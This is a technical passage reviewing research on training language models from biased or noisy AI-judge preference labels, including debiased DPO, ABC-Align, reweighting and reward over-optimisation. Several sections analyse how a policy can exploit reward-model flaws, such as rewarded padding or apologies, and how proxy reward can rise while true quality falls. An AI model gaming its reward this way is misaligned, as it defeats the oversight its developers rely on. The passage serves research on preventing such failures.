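To simulate a poor AI judge, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in datasets of preference pairs. They then restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs, which became the trusted set. They trained small language models, with 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. The naive method runs DPO on all the labels as if they were equally reliable.

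The table shows how often each policy won. For positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier compared the policy's output with the starting policy's. For summaries and dialogue, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's output with reference responses from the dataset. Temperature controls how random the outputs are.

| Task | Starting policy | Naive DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
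| Sentiment | | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 30.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 49.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

The correction closed 77% of the gap between naive and fully labelled training on sentiment, and about 90% on the other two tasks at low temperature. At the higher temperatures it closed the whole gap.

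DIPO did less well, beating naive training by 1.4 to 7.6 points across the same tasks. On summaries, it won 71.7% and 60.0% of comparisons at the two temperatures, while training on true labels won 85.3% and 83.9%. A simpler version of identity preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed dataset and makes no correction, won slightly more often than DIPO on summaries. Adding a second estimate based on the trusted labels alone raised DIPO's win rates to 77.6% and 68.1%. If the penalty stayed the same, this addition also roughly doubled the strength of the training signal, so the extra weight on trusted labels may not explain all of the improvement.

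### Why random flips are a weak test

Random label flips add noise but leave the better answer ahead, although Xia and colleagues describe the flipped labels as biased. About 32% of the labels in the naive mixture are wrong. If people prefer A 73% of the time, 58% of these labels still favour A. The naive policy learns a reward gap of 0.33 instead of 1, so at β = 3 it produces A 73% of the time instead of 95%. Part of its poor performance may therefore come from a weak reward signal, which a developer could partly offset by training harder. The debiased DPO experiments used default settings throughout, so they do not show how much of the improvement training harder would have achieved.

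Noise of this kind doesn't even require trusted labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct it using only the flip rate ε. Their loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

The denominator is Youden's J for a judge that errs equally often in both directions. At a flip rate of 40%, the formula takes three times the loss on the recorded label and subtracts twice the loss on its reverse. Averaged over the random flips, the result equals the loss on the true label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The trained policy's average sentiment score was 0.99, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO. The theory implies that the method needs about 25 times as many labels as clean data would. It also requires a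 good estimate of the flip rate. A judge that prefers long answers has no single flip rate, so the method fails for systematic bias.

The flip experiments also did not include a policy trained only on the trusted 20% of labels. By the calculation above, when 40% of the AI labels are randomly wrong, the corrected push is noisier than the push from the trusted labels alone, so ignoring the AI labels might have worked as well as correcting them.

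### Tests with real annotator errors

Xia and colleagues ran another dialogue test in which the errors came from a weak annotator. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, supplied labels in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of the pairs, so errors were about as common as in the flip experiment. The larger model also judged the results.

| Temperature | Starting policy | Naive DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on the larger model's labels |
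|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| 0.7 | 50.7% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

The correction still helped, but it closed only 53 to 60% of the gap. Naive training did better than it had with random flips. At the lower temperature, it achieved 68% of the improvement from fully trusted labels, compared with 47% in the flip experiment on dialogue. The two tests used different labellers and judges, so the comparison is rough.

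Pham and colleagues compared the two kinds of error more directly. They trained an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with labels from a vision-language model that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, and then with human labels with 20% flipped at random. They measured quality with PickScore, an automatic score trained on human preferences. Correction raised the score from 21.71 to 21.91 with the AI labels and from 21.49 to 21.72 with the randomly flipped labels. Random flips did more damage at about the same error rate. One likely reason is that an AI annotator errs mostly on close comparisons, where choosing the worse response does little harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in preference data is typically higher for complex or ambiguous prompts. Random flips are therefore not an easy test, but results on them do not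 show whether a correction can reverse a consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer.

The image experiments also used labels from real people and included the previously missing comparison with trusted labels alone. The table gives PickScores for two datasets, each with 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 AI-labelled pairs. SDXL is a larger image model.

| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels alone | Naive mixture | Corrected mixture | 5,000 human labels |
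|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

Scores varied by about 0.01 between runs with different random seeds. On FiFA-5K, the correction clearly beat training on the human labels alone and matched training on four times as many human labels. HPDv2 is less informative, because training on even 5,000 human labels scored barely higher than training on 1,250.

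Results with a second annotator, CLIP, cast some doubt on the explanation for these gains. CLIP's labels matched human labels on only about half of the pairs, so they carried almost no information overall. Correcting them should do no better than using the human labels alone, and with SDXL on FiFA-5K both scored 22.57. But with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same dataset, the corrected CLIP labels scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 for the human labels alone. Something other than information in the AI labels must have produced that gain, perhaps the stronger training signal from the amplified labels.

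The clearest sign of systematic bias came from adding AI labels while holding the number of human labels at about 1,200. Naive training peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. Corrected training stayed close to 21.9.

### Whose preferences, and which pairs

The weak-annotator test addresses the objection that the errors were random flips. It does not show that the correction brings a policy closer to what people want, because the same language model supplied the trusted labels and judged the results. The two annotators also belong to the same model family, and the test cannot detect a bias they share.

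Other experiments by Xia and colleagues have the same limitation. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews. People supplied the trusted labels for debiased DPO in the flip experiments on summaries and dialogue, but for DIPO on the same tasks, the trusted labels came from Qwen3-1.7B, which was also the weak annotator in the dialogue test. A separate test of DIPO on summaries used Qwen3-30B as the weak annotator and gpt-oss-20b as the trusted one. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs, and the correction improved on naive training by only 1.4 to 2.3 points.

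Neither group tested debiased DPO with a trusted set that differed from the rest of the data. In the flip experiments, the trusted pairs were a random subset, so every density ratio was 1 and the weights had no effect. The weak-annotator test doesn't cover this case either, because one model wrote all the responses. Pham and colleagues found little gain from weights that vary between pairs, and recommend choosing pairs for human labelling at random.

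A mismatch can arise even when a developer deliberately chooses useful comparisons. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points on casual ones. In a trusted set with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the judge appears unbiased towards length. If the developer then gives it 80% coding questions to label because they seem more informative, it will overrate long answers by 6 points on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect in general and chooses comparisons to account for the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, its method reduced an estimate of the policy's shortfall by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs.

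## Accepting some bias to train reward models on few trusted labels

Debiased DPO, the method of Xia and colleagues, removes a judge's bias on average, but its correction is noisy when there are few trusted labels. ABC-Align (short for "adaptive bias control"), by Frankel and colleagues, leaves part of the bias in place to reduce the noise. It works with any training procedure that follows a gradient, which is the direction and size of the push that a batch of labels gives to the model's parameters. The push on h in the DPO example is a gradient for a single parameter.

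### Three gradients and two weights

At each training step, the developer calculates three gradients:

- g_T, from the trusted labels on a batch of n trusted items
- g_C, from the cheap labels on the same n items
- G_C, from the cheap labels on N items from the large pool

The model then moves along a weighted combination of them:

a × g_T + b × G_C + (1 − a − b) × g_C

Averaged over many batches, the trusted labels give the true gradient, and the cheap labels give the true gradient plus a bias B. B is the same for both batches if the trusted items and the pool come from the same population. The two gradients from cheap labels have a total weight of 1 − a, so the combination has a bias of (1 − a)B, and the weight b affects only the noise.

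Pooling all the labels and treating them alike makes *a* very small. If a judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers and experts pass 70% of another 200, the pooled rate is 71.96%, so the experts have almost no influence. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias of a pooled estimate doesn't shrink as the data grow. Its method instead gives the gap between trusted and cheap labels full weight, setting *a* to 1 and *b* to *N*/(*N* + *n*). PP-SSL, from *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025), also keeps *a* at 1 but adjusts *b* during training. The table places these methods in the same scheme.

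| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 1 | 0 |
| Cheap labels alone | 0 | 1 |
| Pooling all labels | n/(N + n) | N/(N + n) |
| Residual correction | 1 | 1 |
| Doubly robust self-training | 1 | N/(N + n) |
| PP-SSL | 1 | Learned during training |
| ABC-Align | Learned during training | Learned during training |

### What unbiased training achieves

PP-SSL does well when model-generated labels are poor for one group. In one experiment, Shoham and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs, using about 700 trusted labels and 16,500 labels from another model, which had been trained on far fewer people under 30 than over 30. Training on both sets without a correction could be worse than using the trusted labels alone, while PP-SSL had lower errors than either. On house prices, it did about as well as the fixed weight that *PPI++* recommends.

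*PPI-SVRG* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that residual correction has the same form as the stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), an established way to reduce noise in training. SVRG periodically saves a snapshot of the model and calculates the snapshot's gradient over all the data. It then uses the snapshot to estimate how unrepresentative each later batch is and to correct that batch's gradient. Both methods subtract a quantity that shares the batch's chance error, then add back that quantity's average.

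Ao and colleagues combined the two methods and tested the result on handwritten digits, with 3,000 trusted labels and 27,000 model-generated ones. Accuracy rose from 92.7% with the trusted labels alone to 95.6%, and from 92.1% to 94.8% with a different optimiser. The method did worse than the baselines during roughly the first ten passes through the data, because the model was changing too fast for the snapshots to stay useful. The model-generated labels were also unusually good, because the model that produced them was 99.2% accurate and had learned from 30,000 other trusted labels. Training directly on its labels might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

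Their theory also shows that, at a fixed step size, the error bound stops falling at a level set by how much of the gradient from the trusted labels the cheap labels fail to predict.

### The variance floor and the best compromise

Frankel and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for every method with a = 1. Suppose cheap labels are unlimited, so that G_C has no chance error and all the noise comes from the n trusted items. The best choice of b removes the part of this noise that the cheap labels predict, and the remaining variance is a²S/n, where

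S = σ²(1 − ρ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one trusted label, and ρ is its correlation with the gradient from the cheap label on the same item. The factor 1 − ρ² also appeared in the tuned correction for pass rates. Adding the squared bias gives the average squared error of the gradient:

error = (1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

An unbiased method has a = 1, so its error cannot fall below S/n however many cheap labels the developer collects. Lowering a reduces the variance but lets in some bias. The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

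a* = B² / (B² + S/n), with an error of a* × S/n

The table shows the result for S = 1 and n = 50, which put the floor at 0.02.

| Squared bias B² | Best a | Error, cheap labels alone | Error, best unbiased method | Error, best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

When the bias is small, the compromise has a fifth of the error of the best unbiased method, but the cheap labels alone do almost as well. When the bias is large, the compromise barely improves on unbiased correction. It can at most halve the error of the better of these two alternatives, and does so when the squared bias equals the error of the best unbiased method. Its practical advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which alternative is better.

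The formula also implies that the compromise with n trusted labels has the same error as an unbiased method with n + S/B² trusted labels. When B² is 0.005, the compromise is equivalent to adding 200 labels, so its error with 50 trusted labels matches that of an unbiased method with 250. With 2,000, it matches an unbiased method with only 2,200. Accepting bias is therefore mainly useful for very small trusted sets.

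### Whether bias and noise cost the same

The calculation treats a unit of squared bias as no worse than a unit of variance. But over many training steps, noise pushes the model in different directions and partly cancels, while bias keeps pushing the same way. The convergence bound that Frankel and colleagues prove reflects this difference. It multiplies the variance by the ratio of the step size to the largest step size the theorem allows, but counts the squared bias in full at any step size.

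At the largest step size, the two count equally and a* is the right choice. At a tenth of that size, the unbiased method in the first row of the table would contribute 0.002 to the bound, and a* = 0.2 would contribute 0.0033. The best a would be about 0.7.

However, the theorem assumes new trusted labels at every step. A developer with 50 labels must reuse them, so the chance errors in those labels recur throughout training and act much like a bias that smaller steps cannot remove. With a small, fixed trusted set, the case for tolerating some bias in the cheap labels is therefore stronger than the bound alone suggests.

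### Learning the weights during training

The best weights depend on B and S, which the developer doesn't know. PP-SSL avoids estimating them by adjusting b to make the combined gradient shorter. When a is 1, the average squared length of the combined gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. The true gradient doesn't depend on b, so adjusting b can only reduce this average by reducing the variance.

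This shortcut fails once a can vary, because the squared length contains an extra term, 2(1 − a)H, where H is the product of the true gradient and the bias (the dot product, when there are many parameters). Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the cheap labels give 0.2. The shortest combination would give the trusted labels no weight, even though the cheap ones are badly wrong.

Frankel and colleagues estimate H by splitting each trusted batch in half. They multiply the trusted gradient from one half by the gap between the cheap and trusted gradients from the other. The chance errors in the two halves are independent, so the product is right on average. Subtracting the extra term leaves a measure that differs from the true error only by a constant.

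Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which uses the trusted labels alone. After each step, the algorithm adjusts both weights to lower the corrected measure. Frankel and colleagues prove that the average error approaches that of the best fixed pair of weights. In their experiments, they also smooth the estimates of H over time, which reduces noise but means the proof no longer applies exactly.

### Reward-model results

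The main experiment used about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset. Frankel and colleagues kept the original labels on 1, 5 or 10% of the training pairs as trusted labels and flipped 5, 10 or 20% of the rest at random. They then trained only the scoring layer of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and measured how often the model ranked 2,000 held-out pairs correctly.

ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations. With 1% trusted labels and 20% flips, it ranked 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. At 5% flips, ABC-Align was more accurate with 1% trusted labels than training on trusted labels alone was with 10%. It also led by 2 to 4 percentage points on four measures from other benchmarks.

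Random flips are an easy case for a method that tolerates bias, because ranking accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the flips still leave the better response with the higher score.

A separate test with fixed weights casts doubt on how much the learned compromise helps. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align scored about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%. But PP-SSL scored about 67% with its best fixed weight, so poor tuning of b explains most of the gap, and accepting bias explains only about one point.

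The best fixed weights for ABC-Align were near a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, and scored about 69%. These add up to 1, so g_C drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary mixture in which trusted labels make up 5% of the data but get 20% of the weight. A developer could use this mixture without measuring the judge's errors, although choosing the weight would require some trusted labels for validation.

The scores in this test are also hard to reconcile with the main results. ABC-Align scored 9 points lower here than in the hardest setting of the main experiment, despite having more trusted labels and more accurate cheap ones. Frankel and colleagues do not explain the difference.

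### Cheap labels from weaker reward models

Frankel and colleagues also replaced the random flips with labels from real, weaker reward models. They report that these models disagree with people mostly on style, such as length and formatting. The table shows ranking accuracy with 5% trusted labels.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels alone | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
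|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align leads in every row, even the last, where the labels come from an untrained scorer that agrees with people no more often than chance. These labels should be useless, so the theory predicts that ABC-Align will fall back to roughly the accuracy of PP-SSL, 66%, but it scored 71%. This 5-point lead is as large as most of its leads with informative labels, which range from 3 to 7 points. Something other than information in the cheap labels may therefore explain much of its advantage. The image experiments by Pham and colleagues also showed a gain from labels that were right only half the time.

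One possible explanation is that labels at chance level pull every predicted preference towards 50%, which can stop a model from fitting its few trusted labels too closely. In PP-SSL, the two gradients computed from cheap labels cancel on average, so PP-SSL would not get this benefit. One could test this by adding an ordinary penalty on large parameters to the baseline that uses only trusted labels.

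The optimiser may also contribute. All the reward-model runs used AdaGrad-Norm, which uses a smaller step size when past gradients have been large. A method with smaller, less noisy gradients therefore trains with a larger step size, and may learn more in the two passes each method made through the data.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. ABC-Align did better with the labels that matched people 74% of the time than with those that matched 82% of the time. This reversal is possible in principle, because agreement is only a rough guide to the bias in the gradient. But the table has no margins of error, and a 2-point difference may be within the normal variation between runs.

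### Training policies with DPO and GRPO

Frankel and colleagues used DPO to train all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 preference pairs, with 10% of the cheap labels flipped. The table shows how often the policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred response in held-out pairs.

| Method | 5% trusted labels | 30% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 64% | 68% |
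| Pooled labels | 67% | 70% |
| PP-SSL | 69% | 72% |
| ABC-Align | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align with 5% trusted labels did better than training on 30% trusted labels alone. It needs little extra computation because the only additional data to process are the cheap labels on the small trusted set. However, the test only measures how the policy ranks existing responses, not whether it writes better ones.

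The third experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method for training models to reason. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answers get 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58.

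Frankel and colleagues trained the policy on school mathematics problems. They scored eight answers to each prompt with a reward model, and on 5, 10 or 30% of the prompts they also scored the same answers with an answer key. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the procedure non-linear, so they processed the two sets of rewards separately before mixing the gradients. Because the policy's answers change throughout training, there may be no good fixed pair of weights, so they re-estimated B and S from each batch and put them into the formula for a*. These estimates depend statistically on the gradient because both come from the same batch, and the error formula doesn't account for this.

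With 5% of prompts checked against the key, the policy solved 72.1% of held-out problems, and with 30% it solved 75.2%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind. This experiment is the most relevant to AI oversight because the policy generated its own answers and the final test checked whether they were right. However, the gain is modest, and the answer key supplied new trusted labels for every batch of answers, which human experts could not do fast enough to keep up with training.

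### A small average bias that a policy can exploit

B is an average over all items, so a severe bias on a few of them can look small. Suppose 10% of pairs consist of a correct answer and a padded, worse one. People prefer the correct answer in 73% of these comparisons, but the judge prefers it in only 43%. On all other pairs, the judge matches people. If the reward model has a separate parameter for padded pairs, the bias in the gradient is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, and B² is 0.0009.

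With the earlier floor of 0.02, the best a is 0.04, which leaves 96% of the bias in place. The reward model then learns that the correct answer wins 44% of padded comparisons, so it gives the padded answer a slightly higher reward. If the two answers started out equally likely, a policy that trains hard on these rewards (β = 3) will produce the padded answer 67% of the time. If it trained on people's actual preferences instead, it would produce the padded answer 5% of the time.

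An unbiased method can also fail here, because 50 trusted pairs would include only about five padded ones. About 13% of the time, most of those five labels would favour the padded answer by chance. That failure would usually disappear with a new trusted set, but the biased method would make the same mistake almost every time, so repeating the training and looking for variation in the results would not reveal the mistake.

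Ranking accuracy is a poor safeguard against this problem. A reward model that preferred the wrong answer in every padded pair would lose 4.6 points of overall accuracy, which is less than ABC-Align's 7-point lead over PP-SSL in the hardest setting. So even the most accurate reward model available can have a fault that a policy learns to exploit. Frankel and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so their results do not show whether a policy would do this. The GRPO run is some evidence against the worry, since the policy trained partly on a flawed reward model and still solved more problems. But padding and flattery may earn little reward on mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

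Other work on weak supervision raises the same concern. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues warn that a strong model that learns from a weaker one can become confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots, and that overall accuracy is not enough to understand such failures. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is systematically biased in only some situations, as in the padding example.

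A developer who suspected padding could learn separate weights for padded pairs. The bias is large in that group, so the best a would be much higher there. Like correcting pass rates group by group, this needs enough trusted labels in each group and works only for biases that someone already suspects.

### Removing the remaining bias

Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant of ABC-Align that drives the bias towards zero. At every step, it measures the gap between the gradients from cheap and trusted labels on the trusted batch, g_C − g_T. A single gap is a noisy estimate of B, but a running average over many steps can be much more precise. The algorithm multiplies this average by 1 − a and subtracts the result from the combined gradient, which removes the bias that the weights had allowed. The running average must adapt faster than the model changes, or it will estimate the bias for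 an earlier version of the model.

The variant needs memory for one extra copy of the gradient but no extra labels at each step. Frankel and colleagues prove that its bias vanishes as training continues, but they have not tested it in experiments.

The proof again assumes new trusted labels at every step. With a fixed trusted set, the running average would converge on the average gap in that set, including its chance error. In the simplest case, where every batch contains the whole trusted set and the model changes slowly, subtracting this average turns the combination into

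g_T + b × (G_C − g_C)

PP-SSL uses this gradient, with the same floor of S/n. If a developer has 50 trusted labels and doesn't expect to get more, removing the bias would bring back the noise that ABC-Align was meant to avoid.

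## Trusted labels after the policy has changed

A fixed trusted set goes out of date during training because the policy stops writing the kind of responses that people labelled and moves towards those the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain an apology, the reward model overrates them by 2 points, and all responses are otherwise equally good. Training at β = 3 multiplies the odds of an apology by e^6, or about 400, so 80% of responses end up containing one. The average error in the reward grows from 0.02 points on the old responses to 1.6 on the new ones. A trusted set of 200 old responses would contain about two apologies, too few to reveal the problem.

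*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model that fits the old preferences well may still be inaccurate after the policy changes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this problem to the density ratios between the new and old policies. These ratios grow exponentially with the reward, so errors on high-scoring responses matter much more after training.

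### Measurements of over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising but its true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label pairs of responses, and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimised policies against these models and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

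They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(new probability / old probability), in units called nats. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses moves a policy by 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 moves it by 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in true quality followed two formulas:

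best of n responses: d × (u − v × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (u − v × log d)

The constants u and v depend on the reward model. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = u/(2v) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may also reward answers far longer than any in that data.

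More labels helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a recent example from legal reasoning, the reward used for training averaged 1.02 over the second half of the run, while the true reward averaged 0.03. Responses grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

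*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* takes the number of labels into account. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on how far the policy can move, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Ten times as many comparisons therefore let the policy usefully move only about 2.3 nats further. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a small reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy and did not train a new one.

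### Reweighting old preferences

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a four-step method that keeps the old labels but changes how much each one counts.

1. Train a reward model on pairs of responses from the starting policy, then train the policy against it for a while.
2. For each old pair, calculate how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write each response. The product of these two ratios is the pair's weight, as in debiased DPO.
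3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels, using the weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy instead of the original one.

The developer can repeat steps 2 to 4 without collecting new labels for the weight, because people's preference between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them.

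Suppose each old pair contains either two short answers or two long ones. People prefer the longer answer in 70% of short pairs and the shorter answer in 70% of long pairs. If 90% of the old pairs are short, the longer answer wins 66% of all comparisons, so a reward model that can only give a fixed bonus or penalty for length will learn a bonus. If training then reverses the mix, so that 90% of the policy's answers are long, reweighting the old pairs to match gives long pairs a weight of 9 and short pairs a weight of 0.11. The longer answer now wins 34% of the weighted comparisons, so the bonus becomes a penalty.

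With enough data, a more flexible reward model could have learned both patterns from the start. Reweighting helps when a model cannot be accurate everywhere, because it makes the model accurate on the outputs the current policy produces.

Weighting does not correct errors in the labels. If hurried raters prefer padded answers, a weighted reward model will reproduce that preference, and more closely if padded answers have become common. Ackermann and colleagues treat every recorded preference as true, whereas Debiased DPO can combine similar weights with a correction for label errors.

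The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. The table shows how often each policy's output beat a reference response. Two rounds mean retraining the reward model once, and three mean retraining it twice.

| Task and model | Starting policy | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Reweighting, two rounds | Reweighting, three rounds |
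|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

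The improvement is large on summaries and small on chatbot answers. Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for standard training and reweighting.

In a further test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as both labeller and judge. The win rate was 57.0% with standard training, 62.9% after two rounds of the method and 70.4% after three. The improvement therefore does not depend on a particular source of labels, but neither test used human preferences.

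### What reweighting costs

The information lost to weighting grows exponentially with the distance the policy has moved. Let w be the density ratio of an old labelled item, and suppose log w is normally distributed with variance s². This holds exactly if rewards are normally distributed and training reaches its optimum, because log w is then β × reward plus a constant.

Density ratios always average 1 over the old items, which puts the centre of the bell curve at −s²/2. The average of w² is then e^(s²). By the formula used earlier for survey earnings, the effective sample size of n labels is about n² / (n × e^(s²)), or n × e^(−s²). Among the new policy's responses, the bell curve has the same width but its centre is at +s²/2. That centre is the average of log w under the new policy, which is the KL divergence. Therefore s² = 2 × KL, and

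effective sample size = n × e^(−2 × KL)

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, 10,000 old labels are worth about 183 new ones if each label grades a single response. A comparison's weight is the product of two ratios, so its KL divergence is twice as large. The table shows what the old labels are worth in each case.

| KL divergence per response | Graded responses | Compared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 3,679 | 1,353 |
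| 1 nat | 1,353 | 183 |
| 2 nats | 183 | 3 |
| 3 nats | 25 | less than 1 |

A different distribution of weights can give a different effective sample size. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves a policy by 1.8 nats, for which the formula gives an effective sample size of 255 from 10,000 labels. The exact figure for graded responses is higher, at 1,211, because no response becomes more than 16 times as likely. For any distribution of weights, the effective sample size is at most n × e^(−KL), which is 1,353 for 10,000 labels at 2 nats.

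### Clipping and flattening the weights

Developers can limit this loss by clipping, or capping, the largest weights. In the apology example, the 1% of old responses with an apology get a weight of 80 before clipping, and the others get 0.2. If an AI judge's pass rate is 20 percentage points too high on responses with apologies and it judges the rest correctly, its pass rate on the new policy's output is 16 points too high. The table shows how much of this bias a weighted residual correction would remove with 10,000 old trusted labels.

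| Weights | Effective sample size | Bias removed | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 156 | 16 points | 0 |
| Capped at 10 | 865 | 6.7 points | 9.3 points |
| All equal | 10,000 | 0.2 points | 15.8 points |

The cap makes the estimate more precise but brings back more than half of the bias, because it treats apologies as rarer than they now are.

Ackermann and colleagues limit their weights much more severely. They first apply a formula that keeps every weight below 10, then flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. No pair can then have a weight above 1.003, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. Some flattening was unavoidable because their policies could move by tens of nats, and the full weights would then leave almost no usable data. But weights this close to equal correct very little of the mismatch.

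Much of the improvement seems to come from changing the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from retraining the reward model. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference point, as in step 4, and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The retrained reward model may account for the rest, but not necessarily because of its weights. Its chance errors differ from those of the original model, so the policy may lose some of the advantage it gained by exploiting the old errors. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation, but the comparison did not include it. Less severe flattening, with powers up to 0.03, gave no clear improvement over 0.001.

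### Fresh labels on current outputs

The alternative to reweighting old labels is to collect new trusted labels on what the policy writes now, each with a weight of 1. If a developer has 10,000 old graded responses and can collect 200 new ones, the new labels are worth more than the old ones once the policy has moved about 2 nats, or about 1 nat for compared pairs. Ackermann and colleagues chose reweighting because new human labels are slow and expensive, and their method only lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes. But at an hour per verdict, an expert would need about five working weeks to produce the 183 new labels that match 10,000 old ones at 2 nats, so fresh labels are feasible if the developer needs them only a few times.

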